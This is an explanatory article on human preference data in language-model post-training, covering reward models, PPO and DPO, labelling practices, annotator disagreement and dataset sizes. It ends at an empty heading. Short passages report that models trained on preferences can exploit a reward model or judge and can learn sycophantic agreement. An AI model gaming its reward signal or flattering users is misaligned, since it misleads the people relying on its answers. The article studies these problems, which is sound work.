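# Human preference data in language-model training: how much is used, how it is mixed, and how PPO and DPO compare

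## What preference data is and how it trains a language model

Preference data are records of judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Language-model developers use them in post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining on general text. Each record, called a preference pair or a comparison, holds a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In the standard case, a paid labeller reads both answers and picks one. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a language model can also write the answers or make the choice, and that some datasets use a highly upvoted Reddit comment as the chosen answer and a less popular one as the rejected answer.

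*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a preference pair that is easy to judge. The prompt asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen answer recommends a polite acknowledgement and drafts a short apology with a new deadline. The rejected answer begins "Just say you were busy and didn't have time." Most readers would make the same choice. Many real pairs are harder to judge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, and asks which is better. With no answer key, two careful labellers could reasonably disagree.

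### Why developers ask for comparisons

A pretrained model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text like the text it has read, which makes it poorly suited to conversation. Lambert gave the pretrained version of Llama 3.1, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly continued with George W. Bush, but then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training the same Llama model, gave the same answer, added Bush's dates in office and stopped.

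Training the model to score well on a formula can close that gap for arithmetic, where a program can check the result, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary. The nearest thing for summaries was ROUGE, a family of metrics that measure overlap with a summary written by a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) noted that ROUGE correlates poorly with human judgements of quality.

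Another way to train a model is to collect good answers and have it imitate them. Stiennon and colleagues noted that the training loss for imitation does not separate a serious error, such as inventing a fact, from a trivial one, such as choosing a different synonym. It also pushes the model towards every example in the set, including the bad ones. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) described a more basic problem from robotics in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person can often recognise good behaviour without being able to demonstrate it, as with a robot that has many joints and a non-human shape.

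That leaves asking people to judge what the model produces. They could score each answer, say out of ten, but *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. In its tests on synthetic tasks, comparing answers was almost as useful as scoring them. However, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a choice between two answers can hide how strong the preference was, so slight and strong preferences look the same in the data.

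### The order of training stages

A developer usually pretrains the model, teaches it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and then trains it on preferences. Many recent models then go through a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) followed this order in *Olmo 3* and released the data for every stage. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took roughly 56 days to train on a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs, with about 47 days for pretraining and its extensions and about nine for all of post-training.

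This order is a convention, and some developers have reversed it. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon ran supervised fine-tuning, then six stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use, and only then preference training. They argue that a model can learn to score well with a judge of open-ended quality without writing better answers, which is much harder to do with a mathematics checker. Putting preference training last gives the model less time to exploit the judge. During that stage, the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark rose from 38.6% to 53.0%.

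Other developers leave out preference training. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, this is common for reasoning or agent tasks that a program can check. Preference training matters most for tasks without such a check, where developers usually repeat it. They collect new comparisons of the improved model's responses, refit whatever they learned from the old ones, and train again.

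### From comparisons to a score

A training algorithm needs a number to increase, and a pile of comparisons does not supply one directly. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person will prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{e^{r_{\text{chosen}}}}{e^{r_{\text{chosen}}} + e^{r_{\text{rejected}}}} = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

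Suppose the chosen answer has a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 people in 100 would agree with the choice. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 0.73. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

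The hidden scores have to come from somewhere, and the standard source is a reward model. Developers take a language model, often the one that has just been through supervised fine-tuning, and replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust it so that the human choices in the data become as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, this means minimising

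$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the pairs. With scores of 1.2 and 0.2 the loss on the pair is $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31. Had the labeller picked the other answer, the same two scores would give a loss of 1.31. Each training step raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, and the force of the push is one minus the probability that the model gave to the human choice: 0.27 in the first case, 0.73 in the second. The model therefore learns most from the pairs it gets wrong.

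In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested how well reward models predict labellers' choices. They split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the unseen group. Labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. The reward models therefore predicted a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller would, but still got more than a quarter of them wrong.

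Bradley-Terry also assumes that if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, but a group's combined preferences can violate this. Zeng and colleagues construct a case with three labellers, each perfectly consistent, who rank the answers C, A, B; B, C, A; and A, B, C. When their votes are pooled, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. A reward model trained on the pooled votes will learn some compromise, and its output will not show that the labellers disagreed.

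### The objective that PPO and DPO share

The two best-known ways of training on preferences are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO). They start from the same goal, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write in this form:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

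Here $\pi$ is the policy, which is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of preference training, normally after supervised fine-tuning. The first term is the average reward of the answers the policy generates, so it moves the policy towards answers people would choose.

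The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and it equals zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty discourages moving away from the reference model. If an answer has become ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the logarithm is 2.3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty takes 0.23 off that answer's reward. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from its starting point to increase reward.

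Without the penalty, training tends to fail. The reward model was trained on only certain kinds of answer, so its scores for very different answers are unreliable. A policy trained only to maximise those scores will drift towards answers that the reward model overrates. Stiennon and colleagues give this as one of two reasons for the penalty. The other is that it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single type of high-scoring answer. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a small model to continue stories with positive sentiment, letting it move further from its starting point increased the reward but made the text less natural.

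PPO training optimizes the objective in two steps. The first step fits a reward model to the pairs. In the second, the policy generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO uses the scores to update the policy. DPO trains the policy on the pairs themselves with a classification loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived from the same objective, so it needs neither a separate reward model nor new answers.

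### On-policy and off-policy data

Preference data are on-policy if the model in training, or a very recent version of it, wrote the two answers in each pair, and off-policy if other models or people wrote them. Lambert notes that usage of "on-policy" varies. In reinforcement learning research, the term strictly means output from the current state of the model, but people who work on preference training also apply it to answers sampled just before the preference stage began.

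Olmo 3's preference data includes a clear example of off-policy pairs. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the pairs took the chosen answer from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and the rejected answer from Qwen3-0.6B, a model from the same family about a fiftieth of the size. The larger model's answer was automatically labelled as the better one.

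Off-policy pairs are cheap and reusable, but they may teach distinctions between answers the policy would never write. Ziegler and colleagues ran an early test of a related problem, in which the reward model becomes outdated as the policy changes. They compared a reward model trained only on labelled answers from the original model with one they kept retraining on human choices between the policy's latest answers. Both versions used PPO, so the policy wrote fresh answers throughout, and only the source of the labelled answers differed. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with up-to-date labels 71% of the time. On simple style tasks the two did equally well, which suggests that fresh labels matter more when the policy has to change more from the original model.

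A training run can also be online, sampling new answers as it proceeds, or offline, using a fixed set collected beforehand. PPO is online in this sense, and DPO in its basic form is offline.

### Origins

The method came to language models from games and simulated robots. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which showed better behaviour. They fitted a reward model to the choices while a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the system to score well on it. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, even though there was no obvious formula for rewarding one. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and added the KL penalty. Their summarisation models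 mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers liked the results, possibly because they could quickly see that copied sentences were accurate.

Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising labellers more closely and using larger models. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on preferences, to the human-written references 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained by imitation alone, 43% of the time. Longer summaries explained part of the advantage of preference training over imitation, about a third of it in the 6.7-billion-parameter models.

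Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to general instructions and called the result InstructGPT. Labellers preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning produced some of that improvement, and training on comparisons added more. ChatGPT followed later in 2022, and OpenAI said it was trained with the same method, with slight changes in data collection.

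DPO appeared in May 2023. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters, where it matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions. DPO had little visible effect for some months. Lambert, who worked on several of the early DPO models, says the turning point was the release of Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 that autumn. He attributes it largely to the discovery that DPO needed a lower learning rate, the setting for how far each training step moves the model.

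## How human comparisons are collected

Three developers have described their methods in enough detail for an outsider to trace a comparison from the prompt to the training file. OpenAI's account is in the InstructGPT paper (Ouyang and colleagues), Anthropic's is in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), and Meta's is in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). All three paid people to judge answers but asked for different judgements.

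| | InstructGPT | Anthropic | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the prompt | OpenAI's users, and labellers | The labeller, in a live chat | The labeller |
| Answers shown | 4 to 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Judgement | A rating of each answer from 1 to 7, then a ranking | A choice on an 8-point scale | A forced choice with four strengths of preference |
| Near-ties | Labellers could mark ties, which OpenAI dropped | Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences | Meta kept them as "negligibly better / unsure" |
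| Use of preference strength in training | None | None | Stronger preferences call for a wider gap in scores |

### From the prompt to the answers

OpenAI first asked labellers to write prompts, because users of the original GPT-3 rarely sent it instructions. Once an early InstructGPT was running on a public test page, OpenAI collected prompts from its users, who saw a notice that their data could be used for training. It removed near-duplicates, filtered out personal information and accepted at most 200 prompts per user. Nearly half of the prompts were requests for the model to write something, and over 96% of the dataset was in English.

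Prompts from real users show what people want from a model, but the labeller has to guess what the user meant. OpenAI let labellers skip a prompt when the task was very unclear. Labellers who write their own prompts know what they meant, but the range of topics depends on their imagination. Anthropic sent its regular workers ideas for prompts, such as asking the model to rewrite a Reddit post as a newspaper article.

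The answers must also differ enough to be worth comparing. A language model picks each word partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. Meta widened the differences by using two variants of its model and by varying the temperature, which controls how random the picks are. Anthropic drew its two answers from one model or from two. One of its systems typically generated 16 answers and showed the labeller only the one that a reward model scored highest. Late in the project, Anthropic ran several trained models side by side, so it could also use the labellers' choices to compare the models.

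### The choice and its strength

InstructGPT's labellers did the most work per prompt. They rated each answer, marked attributes such as whether it followed the instruction or gave harmful advice, and then ranked the whole set. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so 4 answers yield 6 comparisons and 9 yield 36. These pairs overlap, since each answer appears in $K-1$ of them. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

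Meta chose to compare two answers per prompt mainly to collect a wider variety of prompts. Sometimes neither answer is better, and rating scales handle this differently. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book, contrasts a 5-point scale, which has a tie in the middle, with Anthropic's 8-point scale, which has no middle. Anthropic told its labellers to press a button near the centre when the answers were equally good or both had serious problems. It then left the weakest preferences out of its data and gave the remaining comparisons equal weight.

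Meta put the strength of preference to use by adding a margin $m$ to the reward model's loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

If the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one scores 0.2, the loss is 0.31 without a margin. With $m = 1$ it rises to 0.69, the same as for two equal scores with no margin, so training pushes the scores further apart. In one version, Meta set $m$ to 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". The reward model became slightly more accurate on clear-cut pairs.

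A choice between two poor answers only identifies the less poor one. For Llama 3, Meta kept the two-way choice with four levels of preference strength, but also let labellers improve the answer they chose, either by rewriting it or by telling the model what to change. Some prompts have three ranked answers (edited, chosen, rejected), which make up to three pairs. Anthropic had earlier given its Upwork freelancers an editing option. When they used it, Anthropic replaced their first comparison with one between the edited answer and the original. This affected less than 10% of the data from its final phase. Editing can produce a better answer than the model did, but a person's rewrite is no longer strictly on-policy.

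### Splitting a conversation into examples

Anthropic and Meta collected whole conversations. At each turn, the labeller picked one of two answers, and the conversation normally continued from the chosen one. Anthropic's conversations typically contained about four comparisons.

The developer turns each turn of the conversation into a training example. In the first example, the prompt is the opening message, followed by the two answers to it. In the second, the prompt is the opening message, the chosen answer and the labeller's next message, followed by two new answers. The answer rejected at the first turn does not appear again. In each example, the model trains only on the final pair of answers and uses the earlier turns as context. Lambert warns that splitting conversations this way can bias the data if it is not done carefully. One obvious risk is that a long conversation counts for more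 than a short one because it yields many overlapping examples.

Lambert also asks, inspired by John Schulman, first author on the PPO paper, whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the answers. People may favour answers that agree with them, and a second person would have less reason to. However, separating the two jobs makes long conversations impractical to collect, because the prompt writer would have to wait for someone else to make each choice.

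### Why collection runs in rounds

Touvron and colleagues gathered new comparisons from their latest model before each new round of training, because a reward model becomes outdated as the language model changes. They collected 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as more labellers joined and labelling became faster.

Over those weeks, the share of pairs marked "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply, while the share marked "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute the change to better models, which more often gave two equally good answers. But Meta had also asked labellers to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones, and the average answer grew from 159 tokens to 259 over the same period. The ratings therefore don't reliably measure how much the model had improved.

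The drift makes collection less efficient. For Llama 3, Meta discarded pairs that labellers rated only slightly or marginally better, so as near-ties became more common, it needed more judgements for each usable comparison. In each of Llama 3's six rounds, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data gathered so far, but for DPO it mainly used the newest batches, whose answers were closest to those of the model being trained.

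In the last phase of its project, Anthropic updated its models roughly every week for about five weeks. Its labellers preferred the resulting models, and fresh data also gave better results in a smaller controlled experiment. Bai and colleagues caution that the workforce changed and probably improved over the project, which complicates the main comparison.

### Buying comparisons from a vendor

Most developers hire a data company to recruit at least some of their labellers, and the contract's schedule shapes the rounds of collection. Lambert describes weekly batches, typically delivered over six weeks. In the first weeks, buyer and vendor settle what the instructions mean in practice, and the buyer throws out a larger share of the data than later. The aim is for the comparisons to visibly improve the model by week four or five.

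This leaves little room for delay. Vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, especially for mathematics and coding, so a developer whose model is late cannot always reschedule the work. A team without a working training pipeline may spend the last weeks collecting judgements on models it has little confidence in. Lambert adds that some vendors have delivered what they owed only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. Default contract terms often forbid the buyer from publishing the data, which helps explain why so little of it is public.

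### Who the labellers are

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It chose people who agreed with its researchers on rankings and on which texts were sensitive, and who wrote good answers to sensitive prompts. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%).

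Anthropic recruited US-based workers through Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Early on, about 20 people on Mechanical Turk produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic picked its regular workers by spot-checking how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, because it expected good writers to be good judges. Of the 28 regular workers who answered a survey, 68% were white, 71% had a degree and none was over 54.

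Meta required candidate annotators for Llama 2 to pass four tests. One had 31 questions on grading and ranking answers, and candidates had to match the choices of Meta's own team on more than 26.

These selection methods affect whose preferences the data record. A company that hires people for agreeing with its researchers gets more consistent labels, but it also filters out some honest disagreement. The instructions also affect which responses labellers prefer. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling InstructGPT's training data, but to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were training the model on their own preferences as well as the labellers'.

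Much less is public about recent models. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the public documentation of six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. He found nothing further on how OpenAI chose its labellers or prompts for GPT-4 and its successors. Anthropic says in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that it works with several data-work platforms, but does not describe the workers. In its Gemini documents, Google does not state how much preference data it used or how it filtered the data, and it mentions the diversity of its raters only for "certain" projects. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model had released its full human preference data together with its collection methods.

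### Disagreement between labellers

The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers, cited earlier, could mean that many labels were wrong. If every pair had one right answer and labellers made mistakes independently, that level of agreement would mean that each person picked the right answer about 84% of the time and that roughly one label in six was wrong. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so its data usually don't show which labels another person would have reversed.

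Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Bai and colleagues found that people who discussed harder topics often got lower agreement scores, because choosing between two sophisticated answers was harder, so the 63% figure does not show that the crowdworkers were careless. OpenAI's screening does not fully account for its higher figure, because a separate group of its labellers, who took no screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

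The assumption that each comparison has one right answer is doubtful. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. In MultiPref, four people compared the same two answers, and they disagreed about which was better in 39% of cases. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer separately, and the figure was 24%. Neither figure includes pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. Agreement was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

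The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why people had disagreed. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in style | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

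The percentages come from small samples, so modest differences between the columns mean little. Still, errors cause only a minority of the disagreements in both datasets. In one typical case, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace made the better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and a reasonable person could prefer either.

More careful labelling would not settle such a case. Researchers usually take a majority vote, which reduces a divided group's judgments to a single label. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on these majority labels favoured one answer about as strongly when people had disagreed as when they had agreed. Training on every individual vote did not solve the problem.

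### Bias towards length and agreement

A large dataset can partly average out individual disagreements between labellers, but not the habits they share. Labellers tend to prefer longer answers, as they did in the summarisation work by Stiennon and colleagues, even though length is also their most common source of disagreement. Lambert lists several other shared habits, including favouring certain formatting and judging an answer by its opening.

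Labellers also reward features that merely look helpful. Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful" and warned them that the model invented web addresses, but the workers still often preferred answers with dead links.

Many researchers suspect that human labels teach models sycophancy, which is inappropriate agreement with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this on three datasets. They used a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and to score how far each answer agreed with it. The table gives their results for each dataset, as the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the claim minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

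| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's data) | US crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Labellers in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. When they differed, labellers' preference for the more agreeable answer was often strongest when the user was right, which is not a fault in the labels. This weakens the claim that labellers simply like flattery. The main exception is Chatbot Arena, whose voters strongly favoured answers that agreed with mistaken claims about morals and relationships.

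The differences between the datasets suggest that the collection method matters. Chatbot Arena visitors vote on answers to their own questions, while Community Alignment labellers took part in a project about differing values. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that produced the answers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the method. Even sound labels carry some risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in a dataset are right, a model may learn that agreeing with the user is itself rewarded.

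### Feedback from ordinary users

Developers can also collect judgements from the people who use their products. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a single answer, so it does not produce a preference pair by itself. Lambert notes that some companies may train on this feedback, while others may use it only to compare models.

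Users know what they meant by a prompt, and they often know the subject better than a hired labeller would. But they have no reason to choose carefully between responses. Cai and Li note in *Users as Annotators* (2025) that the usual quality checks don't work, because a company cannot plant test questions among a user's own prompts or ask the user to label the same pair again.

Their solution is to take the two answers from models of different strength, A and B, and watch how often each user prefers the stronger one:

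$$P(\text{user picks A}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,\big(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the share of comparisons in which an attentive person would pick A, and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If $\mu$ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks A 70% of the time, a half-attentive user 60%, and a user who clicks at random 50%. The company estimates $\eta$ from each user's history and trains only on labels from attentive users. In Cai and Li's experiments, this filtering improved the resulting models.

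The method needs a good estimate of $\mu$, because a user who picks A 60% of the time could be half-attentive with $\mu$ at 0.7 or fully attentive with $\mu$ at 0.6. Cai and Li suggest estimating $\mu$ by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen pairs. In its simplest form, the method also assumes that $\mu$ is the same for everyone. A careful user who likes short answers might pick the weaker model half the time because it is briefer, and the filter would classify that person as careless. For cases where $\mu$ varies, Cai and Li propose grouping users with similar prompts, but this would help only if people in the same group also shared the same tastes.

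## How many comparisons developers have used

Published totals for human preference data range from about 9,000 to 1.4 million comparisons. Meta reported the highest total, for Llama 2, in 2023. Most exact figures since then come from NVIDIA, which releases its data for others to train on.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer series began with ratings of single answers and later added direct comparisons. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) had annotators rate single answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the ratings but had each annotator rate both answers to a prompt, one after the other. HelpSteer2-Preference then introduced direct comparisons, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used them for a dataset more than four times as large.

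| Developer and dataset | Year | Prompts | Comparisons | Who labelled them | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries | 2020 | Not stated | 64,832 | Contractors from Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge | Yes |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | 2022 | 33,207 | No exact count; about 200,000 to 1.2 million before ties | About 40 contractors | No |
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless | 2022 | Not stated | About 162,000 | US crowdworkers | Yes |
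| Meta, Llama 2 | 2023 | Not stated | 1,418,091 | Paid annotators | No |
| NVIDIA, HelpSteer | 2023 | 10,459 | None; 37,120 rated answers | About 200 US annotators | Yes |
| NVIDIA, HelpSteer2 | 2024 | 10,681 | None; 21,362 rated answers | About 1,000 US annotators | Yes |
| NVIDIA, HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | Not stated | 9,125 | Three to five annotators per pair | Yes |
| NVIDIA, HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | Not stated | 40,476 | Over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions | Yes |

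Anthropic's total is the sum of five rounded figures in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: 44,000, 52,000 and 22,000 comparisons for helpfulness, and 42,000 and 2,000 for harmlessness. At about four comparisons per conversation, that is roughly 40,000 conversations.

Meta also trained Llama 2's reward models on public datasets, which brought its stated total to 2,919,326 comparisons. (The rows of its table add up to 2,920,903, a negligible difference.) Over a million of these came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, so the total is a poor measure of how much labelling Meta paid for.

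Several papers from 2026 also give totals, but largely for data that others had already released. *EnGRICH* (2026) trained a reward model on 60,000 pairs, including 12,000 with written human critiques from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) assembled 148,211 pairs from six public sources, two of which are versions of the same dataset, UltraFeedback. Adding such totals to those in the table would count many of the same judgements twice.

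### Rankings, ratings and repeated judgements

The figures in the table don't share a unit. InstructGPT's rankings of 4 to 9 answers gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, so the number of pairs from 33,207 training prompts lies between these limits:

$$33{,}207 \times 6 = 199{,}242 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 33{,}207 \times 36 = 1{,}195{,}452$$

OpenAI then dropped the ties, which lowers both numbers by an unknown amount. Ouyang and colleagues say only that the pairs outnumber the prompts by an order of magnitude. Ten pairs per prompt would make about 330,000 pairs, which is what OpenAI would get if labellers ranked five answers to every prompt.

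At the upper limit, InstructGPT would have almost as many pairs as Llama 2, but most of InstructGPT's pairs would be redundant. When someone ranks nine answers without ties, the eight comparisons between adjacent answers determine the whole order, and the other 28 pairs follow from it. InstructGPT's rankings contain between about 100,000 and 266,000 of these adjacent comparisons. For Llama 2, a person made a separate choice for each of the 1.4 million pairs.

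Even the number of InstructGPT prompts varies between sources. Chalkidis reports preference data for about 10,000 prompts from labellers and 41,000 from OpenAI's customers, and wonders how OpenAI could have collected comparisons from customers who had no guidelines. According to the original paper, the customers wrote prompts and hired contractors ranked the answers. Chalkidis's counts also include 17,887 prompts that OpenAI set aside for validation. The training set contained 6,623 prompts from labellers and 26,584 from customers, which gives the 33,207 in the table. OpenAI used another 31,000 or so prompts for PPO, but these had no human labels.

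HelpSteer has 37,120 answers. Its annotators rated each one separately, so their work grew in proportion to the number of answers, while the number of possible pairs grows much faster. A developer can turn such ratings into preference pairs by matching a higher-rated answer with a lower-rated one to the same prompt, although no annotator compared the two directly.

A single comparison can also combine several people's judgements. NVIDIA had three to five people judge each pair in HelpSteer3-Preference and kept the three judgements that agreed best, so its 40,476 comparisons are based on about 121,000 retained judgements. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs from 5,323 prompts, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Four people judged each pair, for a total of about 42,000 judgements.

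The number of comparisons does not show how many people's preferences a dataset contains. HelpSteer3-Preference has over 6,400 annotators, with about 19 retained judgements per person on average. Anthropic's dataset has four times as many comparisons, but early in the project about 20 people supplied most of the data. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which collects votes from the public, had around 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each.

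### What the totals leave out

Most published totals count only the data left after filtering. NVIDIA and its vendor removed about half the annotations they collected for HelpSteer2. If the final dataset has three annotations for each of its 21,362 answers, it contains about 64,000, and the annotators must have produced about 128,000. Meta's total for Llama 2 includes near-ties, which Anthropic left out of its own total.

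Some released pairs are not useful for ordinary reward-model training. HelpSteer3-Preference includes pairs whose average judgement rounds to a tie, and Wang and colleagues did not train on them. In MultiPref, about 26% of individual annotations are ties once very long examples are removed, and *ResponseRank* ignored these ties in training and testing.

Developers also use comparisons to evaluate their models. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic collected 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 others to test 24 versions of its models against each other. Together, these are about twice the size of HelpSteer2-Preference. The table omits them because it covers only training data.

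### One dataset, several totals

Later users of a public dataset often report a different size than its creators did. They may have filtered it, included the validation data or formed the pairs differently.

| Dataset | Lower count | Higher count | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries | 64,832 | About 179,000 | The higher count includes about 86,000 validation pairs |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | About 162,000 | 337,700 | The higher count treats each answer as a separate conversation |
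| UltraFeedback | About 61,000 | 340,025 | One pair per prompt, or nearly every possible pair |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 74,882 | 385,000 | Probably filtering or sampling |

Published counts for the dataset in the first row vary widely. Stiennon and colleagues reported 64,832 comparisons and also released their evaluation data. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists 93,000 training pairs and 86,000 validation pairs in the release. Touvron and colleagues listed 176,625 comparisons from the same source in Llama 2's training pool. The validation pairs account for about three quarters of the difference between the lowest and highest counts, but nearly 30,000 training pairs remain unexplained.

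UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's scores for four answers to each prompt. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used a version with one pair per prompt, in which the chosen answer is the highest-scoring one and the rejected answer is picked at random from the other three. Using all six possible pairs per prompt would give about 366,000 pairs. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists 340,025, close to that maximum. This is more than five times as many pairs as in the one-pair version, although GPT-4 scored no additional answers.

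Stanford Human Preferences consists of pairs of Reddit comments, with preferences taken from votes rather than from labellers. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) lists 385,000 pairs, Touvron and colleagues list 74,882, and *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* lists 93,301. Two models trained on the same public dataset may therefore have been trained on different pairs, which is worth checking before comparing them.

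### Measuring the data in tokens

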